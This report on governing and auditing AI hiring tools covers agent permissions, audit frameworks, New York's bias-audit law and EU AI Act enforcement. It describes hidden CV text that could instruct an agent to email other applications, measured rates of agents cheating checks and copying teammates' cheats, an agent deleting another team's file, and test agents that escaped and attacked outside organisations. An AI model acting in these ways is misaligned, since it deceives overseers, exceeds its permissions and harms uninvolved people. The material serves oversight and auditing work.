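| Reach | No more than 50 emails an hour, and only to current applicants |
| Stop | A recruiter can cut off the account's access without the agent's cooperation |

Limiting how many people an agent can email per hour is a simple and effective way to reduce the harm from its mistakes. Suppose the agent starts telling applicants by mistake that a job has closed, and a recruiter notices after three hours. At 1,000 emails an hour, the agent would have misled 3,000 people, but a limit of 50 an hour would have reduced that to 150.

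As with rankings, recruiters who have to approve too many actions will stop reading what they approve, so the firm should require their approval only for actions that are hard to reverse.

An agent's permissions matter most when strangers write its input, as job applicants do. Hidden text in a CV could raise the applicant's rank in an ordinary ranking tool, but it could also instruct an agent to email the other applications to someone. The safest design has one program read the CVs and another send the emails, with only scores and fixed codes passing between them. The Singapore framework gives other examples of damage, according to Rajah & Tann Asia, such as an agent deleting a company's working code or overwhelming outside systems with requests.

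In October 2026, Singapore added a starter kit for testing agents, which covers the tools they use, the data they access and the decisions they make (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). Checking these is better than checking only the final result, because an agent could book the right interviews but open employees' medical records in the process. The government also introduced an accreditation programme for outside testing firms (Telecompaper, *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*).

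### Agents that cheat

Agents may also satisfy a check without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security start-up Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often 20 models do this on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other extreme, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file another team was still using.

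At these rates, one model would take shortcuts on 80 of the firm's 10,000 applications and another on 6,280, though the actual numbers would probably differ. The margins of error are wide, at 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and an average over other people's tasks may be a poor guide to how a model reads CVs. The ranking also changes with the test. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read, and that resistance may matter more to a firm whose applicants write the material.

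Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Even so, the gap between the best and worst models is large enough to give buyers good reason to avoid the worst ones and to test their chosen model on the actual task.

Groups of agents need a separate test because cheating can spread between them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. If several agents share notes on the firm's applications, the firm should therefore mark a rejected shortcut as wrong and also remove it from the notes.

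Agents also fail in ways other than cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents and labels 17.2% of them as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking. The reports are unverified complaints sorted by a language model, so they cannot show how often agents fail, but they do suggest that a low cheating score is a poor reason to let an agent delete files.

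The firm could test for shortcuts with 300 invented applications that each mention a required licence only on the last page. The agent has to give a score and a reason, and the visible check confirms only that both boxes are filled in. If the agent skips the last page, it will probably write in its reason that the licence is missing.

If it makes no such mistake in 300 applications, the true rate is probably below 1%, which could still affect up to 100 applications a year. The firm should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and the later Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, but the next update could just as easily raise the rate.

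## Auditing an AI system

The vendor and the firm have tested, documented and monitored the hypothetical hiring tool, but they have mostly checked their own work. An audit examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria. Insiders or outsiders can carry it out, and anyone who relies on the result should know which of them did, what they could see and who chose the criteria.

### How an audit works

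Suppose the firm commissions an audit in October, before it decides whether to keep the tool after 30 November. Between June and September about 3,300 people applied, and recruiters read 167 of their applications. The audit could go like this:

1. Fix the scope and criteria. The audit covers version 2.1 of the tool and every job the firm used it for. The criteria are the firm's own requirements, the conditions in its release decision and the vendor's instructions for use.
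2. Secure written access to the logs, the test reports, the stored applications and the tool itself. The vendor controls some of these, so it has to agree too.
3. Interview people who know different things, such as a developer at the vendor, the head of recruitment, two recruiters and a few applicants.
4. Collect documents and compare them with the interviews. The recruiters say they judged every application before seeing its score, but according to the log, somebody had opened the ranking first in 40 of the 167 cases.
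5. Test the system. The auditor picks 100 stored applications at random and runs them through the tool again. If 12 of them get a different score from the one in the log, either somebody has changed the tool or the log is wrong.
6. Grade each criterion as met, missed or impossible to judge.
7. Report the findings with the evidence for them, and list whatever the auditor asked for and did not get.
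8. Follow up. Each finding gets an owner and a date, and the auditor comes back to check.

The fourth step needs both the log and the recruiters' accounts, because the log doesn't show why recruiters looked at the ranking first, and they may not remember doing it. The auditor should also draw the samples, because a client who picks the 100 applications can leave out any that reveal problems.

### Who audits, and what they can see

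| | Internal auditor | Hired outside auditor | Outsider without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company that makes or uses the system | Usually the same company | The auditor's own employer or donors |
| What the auditor can see | Nearly everything, including systems still in development | Whatever the contract allows | Public documents, and results that people share or that the auditor can provoke |
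| Threat to independence | The auditor's career depends on the company | The auditor wants the next contract | Few ties to the company, though the auditor may have a cause to promote |

*Closing the AI accountability gap* (2020), by Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, sets out the best-known method for internal audits. The auditors work for the company but not on the product, and they go through five stages before launch: scoping, mapping the people and processes involved, collecting documents, testing, and reflection, which produces a plan for repairs. Internal auditors can stop a bad system before it reaches anyone, which outsiders can seldom do. However, managers can overrule internal auditors without anyone outside the company finding out.

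Outsiders, by contrast, lack access to the tool and may struggle to gather enough evidence. A campaign group that suspected the firm's tool of marking down group B could send in fictitious applications, but it would see only who got an interview. If the firm invited 2% of applicants from group A and 1% from group B, the campaigners would need about 2,300 applications from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly half as many applications as the firm receives in a year. An auditor with access to the tool could score the same applications in an afternoon.

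Some outsiders get access without a contract. Journalists did in Amsterdam, but only because the city chose to give it to them. For most systems, hiring an auditor under a strong contract is the best compromise available.

### Carnegie Mellon's assurance framework

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe an unusually complete method for hired auditors from Carnegie Mellon University. They call it assurance because they associate audits with looking for faults after release. Assurance, as they use the term, examines how people built a system as well as what it does, continues throughout the system's life, and is meant to help the organisation improve. It is still an audit under the broader definition above.

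The assessor first identifies a specific person for each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. Deployers here are the staff who pilot and install a system, not deployers as the EU AI Act defines them. A responsibility matrix plots the roles against the stages of the system's life, and each cell records how involved the person in that role was at that stage. Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank because the answers differ between systems. In the hiring case, the head of recruitment would have a large part in deciding what the tool is for and almost none in choosing the type of model.

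The stages begin with the "value proposition", meaning whether AI would improve on the current way of working, and end with monitoring. No stage covers retirement, although one of the two systems in the trial had already been retired.

The assessor uses the matrix to decide where to question interviewees most closely. Leaders must explain which alternatives to AI they considered and what would make them shut the system down, while developers must explain how they handled missing values. The assessor asks affected people only a few general questions, such as how they think the model could affect them. The assessor also collects the data, code, models and documents.

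Next comes the maturity matrix, a grid that divides each stage into subcategories. The assessor grades each one twice, once for the process and once for the outcome, as Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading. The whole system then gets one of four final grades:

1. The assessor did not have enough access to judge.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations in the industry.
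3. The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice and the state of the art.

The first grade is a good idea, because a company that withholds its data cannot get a middling result by default. Kim and colleagues also give every subcategory equal weight, which is harder to defend. For a hiring tool, for example, a gap between groups matters much more than whether the software fits existing workflows.

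The report then recommends improvements, taken from the description of the next level up. At the next visit, the assessor checks whether the organisation has made them and, if not, what prevented it.

### One row for the hiring tool

The first row of the matrix concerns a system's purpose, goals and motivation. In shortened form, the levels are:

| Level | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | The team has not considered the purpose | There is no clear purpose or measurable goal |
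| Basic | The team has considered it, but not the main use or not the main users | The purpose sounds reasonable, but it is easy to pick holes in it |
| Intermediate | The team has settled the use, the users and measurable goals, but has not ranked the goals or weighed them against each other | A net benefit is plausible, but may not materialise in practice |
| Industry-Leading | The team has also ranked its goals | It is realistic to expect the benefit in practice, and the ranked goals match the business need |

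The invented firm does fairly well on process. It wrote down its problem, compared the tool with simpler alternatives, and set measurable goals for accuracy and the group comparison. But it never wrote down how many qualified people it would give up to narrow the gap between groups, so its grade is Intermediate.

The outcome is also rated Intermediate. In the test, the tool found far more qualified people than reading applications at random would, so a benefit is plausible. The auditor has not yet seen whether the benefit holds for this year's applicants.

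The firm could reach the next level by ranking its goals in a sentence such as "The group comparison comes first, and we will accept up to 20 fewer qualified people in the top 500 to meet it."

A more generous auditor could argue that the firm has already ranked its goals, because it limited the use of an accurate tool when the group comparison was inconclusive. Three of the six experts Kim and colleagues interviewed thought that applying the framework could produce errors, for example when assessors judge inconsistently. The firm could pay for two assessors to grade the important rows separately and publish both grades where they differ. Even so, a high grade on this row would be very weak evidence that the tool treats group B fairly.

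### What the trial found

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees.

The first was a private company's tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already abandoned. Four people who had worked on it gave interviews. One said the project began because the business was eager to show that it was doing something with AI, and that there was little evidence it was technically feasible. Another said the team had been "building something that no one was asking for". The intended users had little say at the start, responded badly to the tool in testing, and were never given it for their daily work.

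The second was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. Seven people took part, three of them end-users. One end-user wanted concrete information on how the model would affect people downstream but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on the system, so some knowledge about it had been lost. The same end-user struggled with some of the interview questions and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them. No one in need of housing took part, although affected communities are one of the framework's six roles.

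Six experts then heard a ten-minute presentation of the framework and gave their opinions. Three came from financial services, two were lawyers at car makers and one ran a non-profit. Most found the framework comprehensive and easy to learn. One repeatedly called it too high-level, and another thought it was less suited to general-purpose AI. A third expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance.

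The problems in both systems seem real, and most of them stem from the earliest decisions. Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation that can afford only one assessment should probably do it before building anything. Had the document tool been assessed then, it would have failed at less expense.

But the trial can't show that the framework was what uncovered these problems, because the researchers didn't compare it with another method. Four frank conversations about an abandoned project might well have revealed them without any matrix. The researchers had also used the first system to develop the framework, so only the second came close to a fresh test. They applied the framework themselves, so it's unclear whether other assessors would reach the same grades. Nobody has yet followed an organisation to see whether it improves.

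The researchers left a larger gap by not collecting the systems' data, performance results or documents. The trial therefore tested the interviews much more than the half of the matrix that grades outcomes. Kim and colleagues published no final grade for either system. With so little evidence, an assessor using their scale would presumably have to choose the first grade.

The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance, was among the sponsors of the research. Its sponsorship is no reason to reject the findings, but someone without a stake in the assurance market should run the next trial.

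Most such tools get even less testing than this. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 review, by some of the same researchers, which found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI come without even suggestive evidence that they are usable or effective. The review counted only evidence that comes with the tools, so independent studies of a few may exist. A buyer should still ask any auditor what faults the method has found before, and in how many systems.

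### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

Many companies display a certificate instead of an audit report. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI work. It requires a policy, clear responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. An outside certifier examines this management system, within a stated scope, and issues the certificate if the system meets the standard.

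The certifier checks whether the vendor has a procedure for testing its tools and follows it, and may examine a few test reports as samples. It does not run 10,000 applications through the ranking model, and the certificate does not attest that any particular AI system is accurate, fair or safe. As with EN 18286, a vendor whose tool fails the firm's group comparison could still pass, as long as it had recorded the result and was dealing with it through its own procedures. The certificate also does not replace the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires.

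ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Under that standard, certifiers may not advise clients on building the systems they will judge. Certifiers must return at least once a year, and a certificate lasts three years at most. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the audit team to understand AI technology and its risks, and the certifier to allow enough time for the size and complexity of the client's AI work. These requirements make careless certification less likely, but the certificate still covers only the management system.

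The firm should therefore read the certificate's scope before relying on it, because a vendor might have certified its head office while a subsidiary builds the hiring tool. The firm can also ask for the "statement of applicability", in which the vendor lists which of the standard's controls it uses and justifies leaving out the others. It can also check that an accreditation body has approved the certifier for this standard.

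### An outside check on a developer's own claim

Developers of the most capable models publish claims that no certificate covers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claimed that as of July 2026 its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm. The company's previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

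Claude itself reviewed the assessment in the report, but that review is far from independent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, supplied an outside review in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

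If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, the next model may not be safe.

The reviewers were much harsher about the evidence, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

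METR had reached a similar split verdict in May on a different part of an earlier report. METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample, and had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary.

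Auditors of ordinary systems could usefully make the same distinction between whether a claim is true and whether the company has shown it to be true. The hiring tool may well treat both groups alike, but the firm's inconclusive test does not establish that it does.

### How independent is METR?

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and no conclusion changed.

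On 15 October, a few days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models and no equity in the company they evaluate.

Greater access for METR did not mean that the public saw more of the evidence, and readers mostly have to take its judgements on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*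 (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that they should not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the standards that accountants have to meet. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors answer to a regulator.

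Gyges is right about the authority, and the social ties would be a serious problem in a financial audit. But they don't make the reviews useless, since reviewers who wanted only to please Anthropic would hardly have called its evidence far from adequate. The veto is more worrying than the social ties, because readers can see only the reviews that a company chose not to block.

### How audits fail

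The client usually decides what the auditor examines. An employer could order an audit of the model that ranks applicants but leave out its own application form. The report could then be accurate but miss the harm to applicants whose CVs the form cuts short. Letting applicants' representatives add questions to the scope and listing the exclusions on the report's first page would partly address this. The scope also includes the data used for testing, and at least one of New York's mandatory bias audits used randomly generated scores.

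Other audits fail because nobody has agreed what a good result would be. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the most advanced developers is premature. These companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on those tests.

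A hiring tool is much easier to audit, since the firm can at least define a qualified applicant and count them. Even for hiring tools, the available methods cover some areas better than others. Papademas and colleagues found comparatively few tools for explainability and digital security in the OECD's catalogue. An auditor could measure the gap between groups in three different ways without checking whether applicants understand the explanations they receive.

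Companies can also refuse access. Kim and colleagues note that outside assessors often struggle to see a system's results unless the law entitles them to. Even if the firm consents to an audit, its consent does not bind the vendor. If the purchase contract has no audit clause, the auditor may have to judge the tool from its output alone, and should then say so in the grade.

The last weakness is that an audit may not oblige anyone to act. Critics complain that Anthropic has dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Either way, a finding of "inadequate" has no automatic effect on what Anthropic trains or releases next.

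The invented firm can do better with little effort, because it controls whether the tool stays on. Before the audit starts, it could sign a rule that the ranking stays off if any serious finding is still open on 30 November, and that only the auditor can close such a finding. It could also promise to send the report to its workers' representatives within a week, whatever the result. If the auditor then finds that recruiters looked at the ranking first in 40 of 167 cases, the head of recruitment has to fix the problem or go back to reading applications at random.

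## What authorities do when the rules are broken

The invented firm can bind itself to switch off its own tool, but most people affected by AI systems depend on an authority to notice, prove and penalize a breach. New York City's attempt to do this is the best documented. The city began enforcing Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools, on 5 July 2023.

### New York's duties and penalties

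The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires a yearly bias audit by someone who did not help build or sell the tool and has no financial stake in the employer or the vendor. Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using a covered tool on them. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as a disability law, requires one.

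The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day a firm uses a tool without a valid audit is a separate violation, so the theoretical maximum is $547,500 a year, according to *Null Compliance*. Missing notices could cost far more. Suppose the invented firm were in New York and failed to notify 10,000 local applicants over a year. If each applicant counted as a separate violation, the firm could owe nearly $15 million. The wording of the law suggests that each applicant would count, but according to *Null Compliance* it is unclear whether violations are counted per system, per applicant or per job posting.

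The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules limit this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer whose managers play the main part in the decision therefore has no duties under the law (law firm Fisher Phillips, *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes NYC's AI Bias Audit Law*).

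The hypothetical firm could argue that it is exempt because its recruiters decide whom to interview. An applicant could reply that the ranking alone determined half of the applications the recruiters read. Two employers using the same software this way could disagree about whether they need an audit, and neither has to tell the city its conclusion.

### What 391 employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other employers, such as those hiring warehouse staff.

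It would be easy to read this as a 95% rate of law-breaking, but an employer may have published nothing for any of these reasons:

- It uses no automated tool.
- It has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool is not covered.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit and is keeping it secret.
- It sends its notices to applicants by email or post.
- It has put the documents where nobody can find them.

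Some of these cases are breaches and others are legal, but they look the same from outside. The researchers call this "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

The most worrying possibility is that companies are keeping audits secret. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. A lawyer might well advise this, because a published impact ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and losing that case could cost more than the fine for not publishing.

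Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although an industry report put the share using applicant-tracking software above 98%. Not all such software falls under the law, so the gap does not measure non-compliance either. The lack of repeat audits is more suspicious. An employer that keeps using a covered tool needs a new audit every year, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors also posted the new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results.

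Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one register. An official could then sort the register by date and write to every employer whose audit had expired. The register would help less with employers that had never filed an audit. Those employers would also have to declare in writing that they use no covered tool, or explain why theirs is exempt.

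### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

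The 17 are suspected breaches, and one company may account for several. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that they concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it had used neither.

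The department's choice of companies was a bigger weakness than the problems it missed. It picked them from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had published audits, so it inspected companies that had at least tried to comply and left out those that had published nothing.

Otherwise, the department relied on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

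In June 2025, while this review was under way, the department's head, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that there had been few complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the law, and that it preferred to educate businesses first. The lack of money and expertise is a fair excuse for slow progress, but the low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance. Applicants seldom know that software has ranked them, and most of those who called the hotline may have got no further than the Comptroller's staff did.

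In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and again cited its limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. However, it declined to find out why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential breaches the Comptroller had found.

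Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducted the audits in a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The firm would gain business from stricter enforcement. Timko and Schmidt's account matches DLA Piper's on the main findings.

Researchers and auditors disagree about whether the department could have done more. According to *Null Compliance*, the law does not let the department investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it does. The Comptroller seems to have the better argument, because the enforcement clause lets the city go to court over a violation and does not mention a complaint. As a first step, the department could write to all 391 employers in the 2023 study to ask whether they use a covered tool, which would take about 65 hours at ten minutes a letter.

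### What the city has done since

The department has since become much more assertive. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given the department more money and staff, and it now has a research and analytics division, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The commissioner can issue subpoenas, legally binding demands for evidence. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks about them.

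In autumn 2026 Levine set out an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. But the department's early priorities also include pricing and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, and it does not seem to have publicised any fines under Local Law 144. Bills in the state legislature would let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors directly, without waiting for the city.

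### How a national authority would enforce the AI Act

The EU AI Act gives authorities much stronger powers than New York's. Each member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority. From December 2027, a case about the invented hiring tool could go like this:

1. An applicant complains, the vendor reports an incident, or the authority picks the tool for inspection.
2. The authority demands the technical file and the training, validation and testing data. It can also demand the source code if the documents and tests have not settled whether the tool complies.
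3. If the tool breaks the rules, the authority orders the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
4. If the vendor does too little, the authority restricts or bans the tool in its own country and informs the Commission and the other member states.
5. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must restrict the tool too.

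Fifteen working days is too short to retrain a ranking model and test it properly, so the vendor would probably have to switch off the ranking until the model is repaired, which is also safer for applicants.

The Act partly avoids New York's problem of employers who exempt themselves without telling anyone. Vendors must register the tools for which they claim an exemption, so the authority knows whom to check. It can fine a vendor that misclassified its tool to escape the rules. But a vendor that believes its product is not on the list at all registers nothing, so it is as hard to find as those New York employers.

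The maximum fines depend on the type of breach:

| Breach | Maximum fine | Share of worldwide yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a prohibited system | €35 million | 7% |
| Breaking most other duties of providers and deployers | €15 million | 3% |
| Giving authorities false, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million | 1% |
| Breaches by suppliers of general-purpose models | €15 million | 3% |

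For large companies the limit is the higher of the two figures, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for faulty training data. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit in the first three rows is the lower figure. If the invented vendor has 20 employees and a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine for the same breach is €60,000. That is much less than the €193,000 or more that CEPS estimated it would cost to set up a quality management system.

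A cynical vendor could therefore save money by ignoring the rules and paying the fine. An order to withdraw the tool should worry the vendor more, because it would end all sales of the tool in the EU. Authorities that want small vendors to comply should probably rely more on withdrawal orders than on fines.

Enforcement depends on authorities that can act. Member states were supposed to appoint theirs by 2 August 2025, and European Parliament Research lists setting up national governance among the problems that led to the 2026 amendments. It is unclear how many of the 27 countries now have an authority with the staff and expertise to open a case. A list of appointed bodies would not show this, since New York had a responsible agency from the first day and still found only one problem in two years.

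### The Commission, OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's AI Office supervises suppliers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines. It can also order a supplier to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Companies that build on a model can complain to the Office about their supplier, so the invented vendor could do so if its supplier withheld information it needs.

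The first serious test of these powers concerns agents that escaped from test environments. OpenAI models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the agents had attacked any organisations in the EU.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December, although some headlines described an investigation. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open proceedings in December or January.

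The agents escaped during research, which creates a legal difficulty. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all. According to Osborne Clarke's copy, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place "in real world conditions".

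The companies could argue that they planned laboratory tests and that an escape does not make them real-world tests. The Commission could reply that Hugging Face's servers are part of the real world, whatever the companies had planned. Its case would be easier to make if the models involved were already on sale, because the exemption ends when a model reaches the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

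The exemption makes sense for a student testing a small model on a laptop, but less so for agents that can break into other companies' systems, because they can cause harm before there is any product to regulate. If the Commission loses this argument, the Act's rules on the most capable models will have a gap at the stage when developers know least about those models.

### Cases under older law

Before the AI Act, authorities were already punishing companies for their use of algorithms under laws that do not mention AI. One of the clearest examples is the case against iTutorGroup, which hired people to teach English online. Its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant discovered this in 2020 by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued in 2022, and the company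 agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle. It had rejected more than 200 qualified people, so the payment came to at most about $1,800 each.

*Null Compliance* calls this the first settled case of algorithmic hiring bias, but an unusual one, because the software excluded everyone over a fixed age. People apparently wrote that rule, and if so, the software would not count as an AI system under the EU's definition. Discrimination law still applied, because it covers how an employer treats applicants, whatever technology the employer uses.

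A model that merely ranks older people lower is much harder to catch, because two applications from one person prove little. The usual legal tool is a claim of disparate impact, which challenges a practice that puts a group at a disadvantage without being necessary for the job. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that civil rights law is one of the few existing ways to hold employers to account for such systems. Since her tenure, the EEOC has turned against its own guidelines on disparate impact. Applicants can still sue privately, but they have to find the lawyers and the statistics themselves.

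Vendors can also be sued. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, to proceed with his lawsuit against the software company Workday on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

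In Europe, data protection authorities have been the most active. Italy's authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because the company had not properly told its riders how an algorithm rated them or given them an adequate way to challenge the results. In 2024 it fined Foodinho another €5 million over its handling of more than 35,000 riders' data, which suggests that the company had not changed enough after the first fine. Still, the authority could act without proving that the algorithm discriminated against anyone, which is usually the hardest part of a hiring case.

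### When a broken promise becomes deception

Consumer law can give legal force to a voluntary promise. In the United States, the FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and if it matters to their choices, even if the company did not intend to deceive them.

The photo app Everalbum told users that it would delete their pictures if they deactivated their accounts, but kept them. Under a 2021 settlement with the FTC, it had to delete the pictures and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. IntelliVision advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this, and a settlement that became final in January 2025 forbids it from making such claims without proper testing.

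European consumer law has a more exact rule for codes of conduct. Breaking a commitment in a code can be a misleading practice if all of these conditions hold:

- The company has told customers that the code binds it.
- The commitment is firm and somebody can verify it, so it is more than an aspiration.
- The breach is likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

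The second condition is close to the difference between a principle and a requirement. A vendor can safely print "We strive to treat applicants fairly" because nobody can show that it is false. "An outside auditor tests every version before release" is a claim that a customer can check, and the vendor may have broken the law if it skips a version. Unfortunately, a cautious lawyer may therefore advise the vendor to publish only the first sentence.

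The European rule protects consumers, though, not companies that buy hiring tools. WilmerHale notes that New York's consumer law likewise covers consumer goods and services. The invented firm should therefore put the vendor's promises into the purchase contract so that it can enforce them itself.

### What each route catches

The routes differ in the kind of breach they can catch, in how long they take and in who has to pay for the proof:

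| Route | What it can catch | How fast | Who pays to find and prove the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's audit law | Missing, late or faulty audits, but no level of bias | One problem found among 32 companies in two years | Employers pay for audits, the city for inspections |
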